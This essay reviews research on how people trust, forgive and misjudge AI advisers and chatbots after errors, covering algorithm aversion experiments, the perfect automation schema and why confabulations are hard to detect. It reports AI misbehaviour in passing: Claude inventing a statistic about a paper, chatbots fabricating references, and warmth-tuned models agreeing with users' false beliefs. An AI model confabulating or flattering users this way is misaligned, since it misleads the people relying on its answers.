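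The same readiness to go along with a machine can lead people to miss its errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already wrongly marked 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise stated which of its five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark themselves. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers also varied whether the 5 supposedly came from a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

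The harsh mark was three points from the fair one. Teachers' own marks ended up 1.4 points away on average when the harsh mark came from a colleague and 1.6 points away when it came from the AI, so they removed a little over half of the error in the first case and a little under half in the second. That is a difference of 0.2 of a point, or 14%, which rose to 0.3, or 22%, when the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers and regions. For the lenient mark, the source made no clear difference.

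On average, these teachers were somewhat unwilling to let an AI grade, scoring −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. Yet when a mark was too harsh, they corrected less of the error if it came from an AI than if it came from a colleague. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness may look like a sign of competence. If so, teachers could mistake an AI's overly low mark for rigour.

The researchers' statistical explanation is less secure than the result itself. They attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able than the colleague, but they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so the ratings may partly be justifications for that mark.

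Someone who defers to a machine in this way could still judge it too harshly later. People who expect a machine to be right have less reason to check its work, so they miss more of its errors. When they do notice an error, it contradicts a stronger belief, and they have more trust to lose. Neither experiment shows this whole sequence, though. Goulas and colleagues recorded one mark per teacher and never told teachers that the AI had been wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did not have to find the model's errors, because the feedback pointed out every one.

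### When trust falls and recovers

Most people who use a tool for long will see it usually work well but occasionally fail. Three experiments by Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, come closer to that situation. Participants made decisions about loans, simulated X-ray scans or containers in a chemical plant, with recommendations from a supposed human expert, an AI or a conventional decision support system. For half of them, one recommendation was obviously wrong, while the other half received only correct ones.

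The failure reduced trust, clearly in the X-ray and chemical plant tasks and less clearly in the loan task, but it did not reduce trust in the machines more than trust in the human. Average trust was higher for the human expert than for the machines in all three tasks. In the X-ray task, it was 82.6 for the human expert and 65.7 for the AI, across cases with and without a failure.

Each combination of adviser and failure had only about 45 participants, too few for any one experiment to rule out a moderate difference in forgiveness. But the same null result appeared three times, which makes a large difference unlikely.

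A follow-up, *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023) by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, tracked people's trust over time as they worked on simulated X-rays with support that was at first perfect, then made errors, then was perfect again. The researchers told participants that the support came from an AI, an expert or a novice. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI next and the novice least. Trust fell when the errors began and rose again when they stopped, and the pattern was much the same for all three, both in the trust participants reported and in how they behaved.

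The comparison with the novice matters because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also compared the machine with somebody with no special expertise. In the X-ray experiment, people trusted the AI more than the novice at first, but were no less forgiving of its mistakes. So starting with more trust does not by itself make a machine lose more of it after a mistake.

The gap between the ratings of the AI and the expert already existed before the errors. Stachowicz and Idzikowska could not rule out this kind of existing preference.

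People's preference between a human and an AI can also reverse when they are the ones being judged. In the 2022 experiments, Rieger and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a decision was being made about them. Those in the loan task had trusted the human more as an adviser, but they were more willing to let an AI alone assess them (3.7) than a human alone (2.8). The researchers think that people who are about to be judged care most about avoiding personal bias.

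### Errors followed by an apology

Unlike a satnav, a chatbot usually apologizes when a user points out a mistake, often immediately and at some length. A 2026 experiment published in *AI & Society* tested whether apologizing helps. The figures here come second-hand from *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary of the research by the consultancy OwnYourAI.

Participants estimated either people's weight, which has a correct answer, or their attractiveness, which does not. They took advice from an AI or a human expert and saw it give accurate estimates before making a large error. The adviser then either did not apologise, apologised without giving a reason, or apologised and gave one. The reason could be internal, such as the tool's inability to handle certain features of an image, or external, such as a lack of similar images in the information it had been given.

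Weight on advice, which measures how far people move their estimates towards an adviser's, fell by 0.45 after an AI erred and apologised, and by 0.34 after a human expert did. If people had moved 70% of the way towards the advice before the error (a made-up starting point), they would now move 25% of the way towards the AI's and 36% of the way towards the expert's. The fall after an AI's error was larger for estimates of weight than for judgements of attractiveness. Among these experiments, the comparison between the AI and the expert comes closest to the popular claim, because it measures behaviour after both make the same kind of error.

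People said they had lost about as much confidence in the human as in the AI, but they acted as though they had lost more in the AI. A questionnaire alone would not have detected the greater loss of confidence in the AI.

An apology without a reason restored neither reliance nor confidence in the AI. Giving a reason helped restore reliance in the weight task, and an external reason worked better than an internal one. The external reason also worked better for the AI than for the human expert. That is not so surprising, because a colleague who blames a mistake on missing documents can sound evasive, whereas a program really does depend on its input. The summary suggests that users see an AI's competence as fixed, so an admission of incompetence gives them no reason to expect improvement.

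However, internal and external reasons for a machine's mistake are hard to tell apart. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a study of online health consultations, treats an AI that blames inaccurate data as accepting responsibility. In the apology experiment, an AI that blamed gaps in its data counted as shifting responsibility elsewhere. Researchers who disagree about whether a machine should take the blame may therefore be classifying the same excuse differently.

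Studies of conversational AI also favour explanations. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) found that 162 participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error to formulaic or purely sympathetic ones, although they sometimes preferred sympathy when the error involved bias. Researchers at TU Dortmund had 261 people use a conversational AI that failed and then tried to repair the damage. Human-like repair and an explanation of how the system worked restored stated trust about equally well, but people who received the explanation went on to use the system more. Behaviour again differed where stated trust did not, this time in the machine's favour. Neither study included a human who made the same error, so they can't be used to compare reactions to machines with reactions to people.

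### Taking advice and judging it

Studies in this literature disagree partly because they ask participants to do different things. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis, which found that people generally preferred human advice in studies where they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated AI and human advice about equally in studies where they only evaluated it as bystanders. For instance, people might rate an AI's health plan as highly as a person's but be less willing to follow it.

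This finding is about advice in general, not advice that has just turned out to be wrong, but it affects how to read experiments on errors. People who read a story about someone else's bad advice may not show the reluctance they would feel if their own money or health were involved. So a study in which people rate an AI's answers without using them may underestimate how wary they would be in practice.

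The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt distant or had little personal relevance. This partly explains why Logg and colleagues' participants did not favour the human, since guessing a stranger's weight matters very little to most people. But a weaker preference for humans should only bring the two sources level, so something else, perhaps the task being numerical, must have led participants to favour the algorithm.

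People do not always prefer a human when a decision matters to them personally. Rieger and colleagues asked participants to imagine being loan applicants, who have a great deal at stake, and participants in that role preferred the machine. However, a loan applicant has to accept the decision, whereas someone receiving advice can ignore it and so has less to fear from the adviser's prejudices.

### Why the experiments disagree

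The clearest evidence that people lose trust in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake comes from Dietvorst and colleagues and from the apology experiment, while Rieger and colleagues repeatedly found no such effect. Several differences in study design probably contribute to this disagreement, but no single one explains it.

One is how bad the advice was compared with what people expected. Participants in the admissions task greatly overestimated the model, then saw it miss by a wide margin almost every time. In the 2022 X-ray experiment, by contrast, the advice was right at least 90% of the time, but participants put its reliability at only 77%. They underestimated it whichever adviser it came from. An occasional mistake is less likely to overturn people's opinion of a source that is more reliable than they think.

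The experiments also differed in whether people had a chance to regain trust. In the follow-up X-ray experiment, people kept working with the adviser after its errors and could see that it was right again. In the admissions task, participants made one choice for all ten remaining forecasts and received no further feedback. That choice recorded their opinion at its lowest point, so it can't show whether they would have returned to the model after a few good forecasts.

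An all-or-nothing bet also turns small differences in opinion into large differences in behaviour. Among people who had watched both the model and the stranger, confidence in the two differed by a tenth of a point, but anyone who even slightly preferred the stranger had to rely on the stranger for all ten forecasts. Weight on advice is a finer measure, because people can trust a source a little less without abandoning it.

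But the apology experiment used that gentler measure, compared the AI with an expert, and showed people accurate advice before the error, and people still penalized the AI more than the expert. The task may explain this. Reliance on the AI fell further when people were judging weight than when they were judging attractiveness, and people may be less tolerant of a machine that gets a measurable quantity wrong. However, the X-ray and chemical plant tasks also had correct answers, and people forgave the AI as readily as the human in those. The apologies could also have contributed, if people value an apology more from a person than from a program.

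The findings are mixed for chatbots. In the apology experiment, reliance on the machine fell more when the task had a correct answer, as a question of fact does. But a user who catches one false answer among many good ones is more like Rieger and colleagues' participants, whose trust in the AI recovered as fast as their trust in a person. Their trust recovered because they could see that the later recommendations were correct. A chatbot's user has to check the later answers to know that.

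## What do people expect of software that they do not expect of people?

How much a mistake lowers someone's trust depends partly on what they expected, and people have had decades to learn what to expect of software. A calculator gives the same answer to the same sum every time. A library catalogue or banking app displays a stored record, and if there is none, it shows "no results" or an error message instead of a plausible substitute. Software often goes wrong, but usually visibly, by freezing, crashing or failing to open a file. Most people therefore have good reason to believe an answer that appears on the screen in the normal way.

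Chatbots break every part of this pattern. They can answer the same question differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when researchers asked it three times for someone's birthday. They compose answers instead of looking them up, so a missing record doesn't trigger an error message. A program that searched Illingworth and Jack's paper for "27%" would have reported that it found nothing, but Claude produced a fluent sentence.

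People expect much less precision from a colleague than from software. Colleagues forget things, guess when in a hurry and tell a story differently the second time. Listeners allow for this. In return, an unsure colleague often hesitates, and one who has made a mistake usually remembers the correction and may have to apologise or put things right.

A chatbot guesses as a colleague does, but often without sounding hesitant. If a user corrects it in one conversation, the correction may not carry over to the next. Whether its false answers surprise users depends on what they think it is.

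### How users picture a chatbot

Many Americans think of a chatbot as ordinary software. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI, and Mishra (2026) reanalysed the data in *How do people think AI works?*. Asked what a chatbot does with a question, 45% thought it was "looking up the exact answer in a database", 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background wrote each reply. Only 28% chose the most accurate description, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

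Each of these beliefs leads to a different expectation about errors. If a chatbot looked up its answers in a database, a false answer would mean that somebody had entered a wrong fact, which ought to be rare and easy to correct for good. Only the guessing description makes false answers a normal result of how the system works. About half of the respondents (51%) knew that AI systems can make things up. Another 21% thought "hallucination" meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI.

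Expecting a chatbot to look things up like a database is less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots can now search the web. A user who sees a chatbot list its sources has some reason to think that it looks things up. But the model still composes its answer from what the search returns. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* explains that the model also keeps no access to its training text, so Gemini cannot tell whether that text included a particular book. Comparing a chatbot to a database or a person doesn't prepare users for this, because a database can list its contents and a person can usually remember whether they have read a book.

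When people describe AI in their own words, they compare it to people as well as to software. *From tools to thieves* (2025) sorted metaphors for AI from members of the public. Search engines accounted for 9%, teachers for 3% and friends for 2%, while other people chose tools or assistants. People who compare AI to a person do not always tolerate mistakes. One participant wrote that AI is like a professor "because it always has the answer", while another compared it to "a good to average personal assistant" who gets tasks right most of the time. A false answer would presumably shock the first participant more.

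People who think of a chatbot as a machine can still tolerate its mistakes. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how users react to nonsensical hallucinations. Users who had a computer science background or had used LLMs heavily treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, which they found uncanny, and they became more afraid of AI in general. The trouble comes from expecting a machine never to produce nonsense, and the experienced users thought of ChatGPT as a machine that sometimes does.

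### The perfect automation schema

Researchers who study automation call this ready-made set of expectations the perfect automation schema. People who hold it believe that automation performs almost perfectly and that it either works or is broken. The idea grew out of work by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, including a report for the US Army on why people ignore automated aids that would help them and rely on aids that mislead them.

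*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment on spotting a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. Participants would see 200 photographs, about half of which contained a soldier, for about three-quarters of a second each. Some learned that a computer program would help by looking for suspicious contrasts, and others that they would see a previous participant's decisions. The researchers warned everyone that the helper was not perfect, then asked how many mistakes it would make. The average guess was 14 for the program and 46 for the person. Tossing a coin would produce about 100 mistakes.

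High expectations did not make people rely on the program. In related experiments, participants gave their own answers before they saw the program's, then chose whether their own answers or the program's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own.

In one of the experiments, many participants wrote that they bet on themselves because they felt they ought to earn their own reward. Among those with a human helper, 44% gave a reason of this kind, compared with 17% of those with a program. Participants apparently felt it was less fair to live off another student's work than off a computer's. So people may decline a person's help out of manners as well as distrust, and experiments that measure only reliance may underestimate how much people trust one another.

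*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire that measures the schema's two beliefs separately. In two studies, participants filled it in, worked with automated aids that made mistakes, and reported how much they trusted the aids. The two beliefs were only weakly related. People who thought that automation either works or is broken, which the researchers call all-or-none thinking, lost more trust after errors, but people with high expectations did not. Rieger and colleagues' X-ray experiment fits this, because participants trusted the AI more than the novice at first but lost no more of that trust when it made mistakes.

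In *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, Capiola, Alarcon and colleagues (2023) point out that answers to the questionnaire's questions about the same belief did not agree well with one another. They wrote a new version, and they describe the second part of the schema as low forgiveness after a system fails. All-or-none thinking is a belief about how machines fail, so it supplies a reason for not forgiving them, whereas people's reports that they do not forgive machines mostly restate the behavior to be explained.

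### What one error implies

An invented example illustrates why this belief has such an effect. Suppose a user believes that a machine is either sound, in which case 1% of its answers are wrong, or broken, in which case 40% are wrong. At first, the user puts the chance that it is broken at 10%. Then the machine gives a wrong answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

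chance that the machine is broken = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.040 / 0.049 ≈ 82%

The numerator is the chance that the machine is broken and makes an error. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the machine is working and still makes an error. Working machines hardly ever make errors, so this error probably came from a broken one.

The same user believes that a colleague is either competent and wrong 15% of the time, or not competent and wrong 40% of the time. Again the user starts with a 10% chance of the worse case. After one wrong answer,

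chance that the colleague is not competent = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.040 / 0.175 ≈ 23%

Competent people make plenty of mistakes, so a single mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. The table follows both cases a little further.

| Illustration | Machine | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the worse case before the error | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of the worse case after the error | 82% | 23% |
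| Expected chance of a wrong answer before the error | 5% | 18% |
| Expected chance of a wrong answer after the error | 33% | 21% |
| Right answers needed to bring the chance of the worse case back below 10% | 8 | 3 |

Before the errors, the machine looks like a much better source than the colleague, and afterwards it looks like a worse one. A user who then switches to the colleague is reasoning correctly from those beliefs. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made a similar but much smaller reversal when they watched both forecasters.

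Users are right to expect many machines to make almost no errors when they work properly. A calculator that gets one sum wrong is probably broken, and nobody should keep using it for their accounts. But a chatbot in perfect working order still gives some false answers. The user reasons correctly from a mistaken belief that a sound chatbot is wrong only 1% of the time. A user who expected it to be wrong 15% of the time would react to its error exactly as to the colleague's.

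The arithmetic also fits Huber and colleagues' finding that high expectations alone do not predict a loss of trust. Suppose a second user believes that machines are wrong 1% of the time or, at worst, 3%, again with a 10% chance of the worse case. One error raises that chance to 25%, but the expected rate of wrong answers rises only from 1.2% to 1.5%. This user thinks as highly of machines as the first but does not consider that a machine might be broken, so one error does little to reduce their trust.

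None of this shows that people reason this way. Some may not start out believing that machines are nearly perfect. In Rieger and colleagues' first X-ray experiment, participants underestimated how reliable the advice was. People who never expected near perfection have no reason to conclude from one error that the machine is broken.

### Models fail in unexpected places

The example treats all questions as equally hard, but people pay attention to which question the source got wrong. Most people would not ask a new colleague who cannot add fractions to check an engineering calculation. Their caution is reasonable with a person, because people who fail at easy tasks usually fail at harder ones of the same kind.

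People's expectations of software are a poor guide to language models. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, calls ability "jagged" when it is highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in others, and users cannot tell beforehand where the errors are likely. A small change in how somebody phrases a request can turn a success into a failure. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) recall in *Human Learning about AI* that an early version of ChatGPT passed a business school course but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

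Dreyfuss and Raux wanted to know whether people judge AI by what humans find difficult. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, the 2023 model they tested, got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult. But it got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly every adult got right.

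Participants then predicted who would solve which problems. For each ten percentage points of extra difficulty, they lowered their predictions by about 6.5 points for a randomly chosen person and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's real success rate hardly changed. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, and they write it as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

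λ is 0 for someone who judges the AI entirely on its own record and 1 for someone who assumes it fails wherever people fail. The higher λ is, the more a mistake on an easy problem counts against the AI. Participants who saw ChatGPT fail on an easy problem did lower their predictions of its performance on other problems more than those who saw it fail on a hard one.

Projection can also lead people to rely on AI too much. In a second experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78% of "blue" problems and 23% of "green" ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for green problems. But somebody who thinks of ability as a single quantity, as people tend to with a colleague, may conclude from the green problems that the AI is better overall and use it for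 everything.

When the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if it were typing them, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a nameless "black box". This mistake would lose a participant only about one success over the final twenty problems, ten of each colour, since the best policy would bring about 14 successes and using the AI throughout about 13. Each group had fewer than 60 people.

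A third experiment used real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. From its conversations, Dreyfuss and Raux paired equally useless answers to the same question, one a more understandable misunderstanding than the other. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. A reply about where in the car to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misread the question that way. A reply about brands of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents only one answer from each pair. About half saw the understandable errors, and the rest saw the strange ones.

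Strange errors reduced trust 75% more than understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the people who saw strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable errors. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second, or about 6 and 15 people, then used the chatbot.

By this measure, a reader who catches Claude's 27% could see it as a malfunction or a bluff, depending on how they think Claude produced it. If they assume that Claude had the paper open, they will find the error bizarre, since no one could read about those poetry workshops and come away with a percentage for memory. They may find it quite understandable if they assume that Claude guessed from the title, because a student who had not done the reading might write the same thing.

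### Guessing from one answer to the next

Chatbot users ask about many subjects besides mathematics. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another, using questions from 79 kinds of test. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most participants did not change their estimate. This was reasonable where the questions were unrelated, since a correct answer about a television sitcom should not affect anyone's view of a model's arithmetic.

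Mistakes changed people's minds more often than successes. The researchers trained a statistical model on the answers to estimate how people would react to other pairs of questions. The estimated chance that somebody would revise their estimate averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Again, easy questions could matter a great deal. For example, seeing a language model answer a basic question about colour correctly would make little difference to what people expected of it in chemistry, but a wrong answer would make them more likely to revise their view.

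These inferences can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do advanced (multivariable) calculus but not basic (single-variable) calculus. A user who tries the first model soon learns to use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. A user who sees the second solve an advanced problem may assume it can do all mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

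Real models surprised people in similar ways. Llama-2, a 2023 model, calculated an economic quantity correctly but then failed at basic arithmetic, and it kept track of the players in one football puzzle but not in a nearly identical one. Seeing it get one question right had made people more confident that it would get the other right.

Perhaps because chatbots converse, people assume that a chatbot's strengths and weaknesses go together as a person's do. They do not assume this about ordinary software, and no one expects a calculator that is good at long division to write a letter. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants made the same assumption about AI agents even after seeing evidence against it. A user who expects a machine's accuracy and a person's pattern of ability will misjudge both how accurate a chatbot is and which tasks it does well.

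### Do easy errors put people off a tool?

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that people would be less willing to use an AI tool that failed at simple tasks than one that failed at complex tasks. They tested this on 577 American adults, using a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions.

Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on each new diagram they saw. A successful diagram would earn them $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules the best strategy is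 to bid what the chance is worth, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a bargain.

More errors lowered the bids, from an average of $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

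Participants also reacted mildly to errors in general. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth about $0.45 to its user on average, and one that succeeds half the time is worth $0.25. The difference is 20 cents, but the bids differed by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

The gradual decline also does not look like all-or-none thinking. The user in the invented example, who thinks a machine is either sound or broken, would put the chance that the tool is broken at only about 5% after one error and nine successes, but at over 99% after three errors and seven successes. Such a user's bids should drop sharply between one error and three, then stay level. The average bids instead fell by similar amounts at each step. However, averages could hide individuals who gave up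 suddenly at different points, and the experiment cannot show how much the first error matters because no group saw a tool that made no errors.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can tolerate a tool that fails in ways a person wouldn't, as long as they can tell where it fails. In the extreme case, nobody distrusts a calculator for being superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. In the experiment, the failures all fell at one end of the range and participants saw a summary of the results, so the pattern was probably easy to learn. A chatbot's failures rarely follow such a simple pattern.

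The result also does not fully contradict Dreyfuss and Raux. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, participants in the diagram experiment did react more to errors on simple tasks. As in several earlier studies, what people reported differed from how they acted.

### Has experience changed what people expect?

Dzindolet and colleagues asked their question about soldiers and photographs more than twenty years before ChatGPT existed. Perhaps years of chatbot use have since taught people that software can be fluent and wrong. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, including roughly a quarter who use them daily. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years. Part of that rise may be due to a change Pew made to its question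 in 2026.

Few people now seem to expect near-perfect answers. In Verasight's *How people are using AI while trust lags*, 51% of adults said they could trust AI to provide correct information only some of the time, and another 12% said none of the time. A user who expects 14 errors in 200 answers would hardly say either. Pew Research Center found that 53% of Americans who have come across AI summaries in search results have at least some trust in them, but only 6% trust them a lot.

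Some heavy users have also learned from experience which tasks LLMs do badly. The graduate students whom Viana and colleagues interviewed often trusted an LLM with code, brainstorming or personal advice but not with summaries, citations or basic calculations. This would seem backwards to anyone who expected AI to be best at the tasks people find easiest, since adding up seems easier than programming.

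The diagram experiment offers weak evidence of the same effect. Only participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI clearly bid less after errors on simple diagrams, and only when they had seen five such errors. In that condition, they bid 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely. Anthis and colleagues found this by exploring the data afterwards, and people who follow AI news may differ from others in many ways.

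Yet experience does not seem to have taught most users how chatbots work. In Mishra's analysis, 44% of regular users thought a chatbot looks up its answers in a database (compared with 45% of all adults), and only 27% knew that it predicts words. Regular users were no more likely than people who never used chatbots to know that AI can make things up (49% against 52%, a difference within the survey's margin of error).

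These findings are compatible, because people can learn that a chatbot is often wrong without learning why. Someone who thinks of it as a database may conclude that it is a bad one. Their expectations fall, but their all-or-none thinking may survive. In Huber and colleagues' studies, all-or-none thinking was the part of the schema that predicted a loss of trust, while high expectations did not. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), drawing on earlier research, notes that people tend to decide that an LLM either can or cannot do something. A user who catches two invented references and decides that chatbots "can't do references" no longer believes in perfect machines, but still divides tasks into those chatbots can do and those they can't.

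## Why is a chatbot's false answer hard to spot?

A false answer can annoy only people who find out it is false, and many never do. Illingworth knew Claude had invented the 27% because Illingworth had written the paper. Any other reader would have needed another way to decide whether to believe Claude's summary, and would probably have judged it the way people judge one another.

### How listeners judge a speaker

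People learn most of what they know from others, so they need some protection against mistakes and lies. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans have mental mechanisms for this, which they call epistemic vigilance. Listeners compare a claim with what they already know. They also judge whether the speaker is competent enough to have the right answer and honest enough to give it.

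Listeners can't observe a speaker's competence or honesty directly, so they rely on signs. Unsure speakers often hesitate, and some state how sure they are. A speaker may have an obvious reason to mislead. Most speakers also have a reputation, and a listener who knows them remembers how often they have been right.

Confidence is an imperfect sign that an answer is right, because anyone can sound confident. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that people take this into account when they judge witnesses. People generally believe confident witnesses more than unsure ones, but an error damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was sure of it than if they had admitted some doubt. Afterwards, the less confident witness may even seem more believable. Listeners apparently care whether speakers know when they might be wrong.

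This gives speakers a reason to be careful. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of their listeners' vigilance. A colleague who bluffs in a meeting risks losing everyone's trust. Petrocelli's participants bluffed less when they expected to answer to someone who knew more than they did.

A user's suspicion doesn't put this kind of pressure on a chatbot. The people who rate its answers during training do influence it, and they often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

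### The same signs in a chatbot's answer

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new difficulty.

Chatbots rarely show hesitation when they guess. A person who is guessing may pause or trail off, but a chatbot's guess usually appears on the screen at the same pace as the rest of its text. The model's token probabilities partly reflect its uncertainty, but the software does not normally display them.

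Chatbots can state how confident they are, but the statement may have little to do with the model's knowledge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 whether to say it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure when it explained its answers to multiple-choice questions. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the model had to choose what they have in common immediately afterwards. It gave the correct answer, velocity, whichever level of confidence it was told to express.

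When told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 wrote in its explanation that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. When told to sound sure and be brief, it wrote that collisions conserve velocity, which is false (they conserve momentum). Both explanations read smoothly, and neither would have helped a reader who knew little physics decide whether to believe the answer.

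When a person makes a claim, their motive helps us judge whether to believe it. A buyer, for example, discounts a salesman's praise of a car because the salesman wants to sell it. Claude had nothing to gain from the 27%, which might reassure a reader who looks for motives, but a chatbot can confabulate without one.

A friendly manner can make the problem worse. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute trained language models to be "warmer", and *AI models that consider user's feeling are more likely to make errors* reports that they defined warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. The warm models were also about 40%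 more likely to agree with a user's false belief, and their accuracy fell most when users expressed sadness. Users who took warmth as a sign of good faith would therefore have trusted the less accurate models. However, the researchers tuned these models for the experiment, and a more careful developer might avoid the problem. Lujain Ibrahim, a doctoral student at the institute, says that people also find it hard to be very friendly while telling someone a difficult truth.

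A chatbot's reputation is only a rough guide to whether a given answer is right. A colleague may be known as good on tax but hopeless on dates, while "Gemini" or "ChatGPT" is one name for answers on every subject. The model behind the name also changes. Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon in its app with a newer model, so a user who had chosen the app because Argon rarely guessed would have had to judge the new model from scratch.

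Even a regular user can't reliably judge a chatbot by its past accuracy, which ought to be the best sign of all, because people can count only the errors they notice. Suppose that a chatbot answers 50 questions and gets ten wrong, but the user notices only three of the mistakes. The chatbot was right 80% of the time, but the user would think it was right 94% of the time. Each false answer the user misses counts as a correct one, which makes the next false answer easier to believe.

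Chatbots also supply exact percentages and lists of references, which people associate with careful work. Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked several chatbots for ten scientific references at a time. The median score for completeness was 40%, and in 25 attempts no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. Some of the papers did not exist. According to the article, "references look like proof", and few lay readers will look up ten papers to check them. The overstated citations that Illingworth now sees more often may be harder to catch, because the link works and the paper exists, so the reader has to read the paper to find the problem.

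If all these signs fail, the listener can still ask whether the claim is plausible. This works well against many human mistakes and against the occasional odd error, such as solar salt in a pasta recipe. It works less well against most confabulations, because a language model's guesses are usually plausible. For example, a chatbot might invent a finding that a poetry-writing workshop improved people's memory, which could well be true. A finding made up at random would probably be less believable.

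### Fluency and friendliness

Experiments suggest that people let a good style make up for bad content. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The eloquent system's errors may still have lowered its rating, since a system that was both eloquent and accurate might have scored higher than either.

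Style can sway people even when their task is to evaluate the answers. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several anonymous language models over three increasingly demanding rounds. The evaluators had explicit criteria but often confused them, for instance mistaking relevance for correctness. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features, and well-written wrong answers passed as credible. People who only want an answer, and aren't looking for faults as these evaluators were, will presumably check less carefully.

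Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational manner makes people believe things they would otherwise doubt. They told 477 participants that their task was to help try out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. One of the more extreme falsehoods, reported in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

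Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar trace this to the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions as humans can. The conversational style made people less likely to think this way. Participants seem to have treated the assistant's social skill as evidence for its claim about ginger, even though a machine can be excellent at conversation and wrong about oncology.

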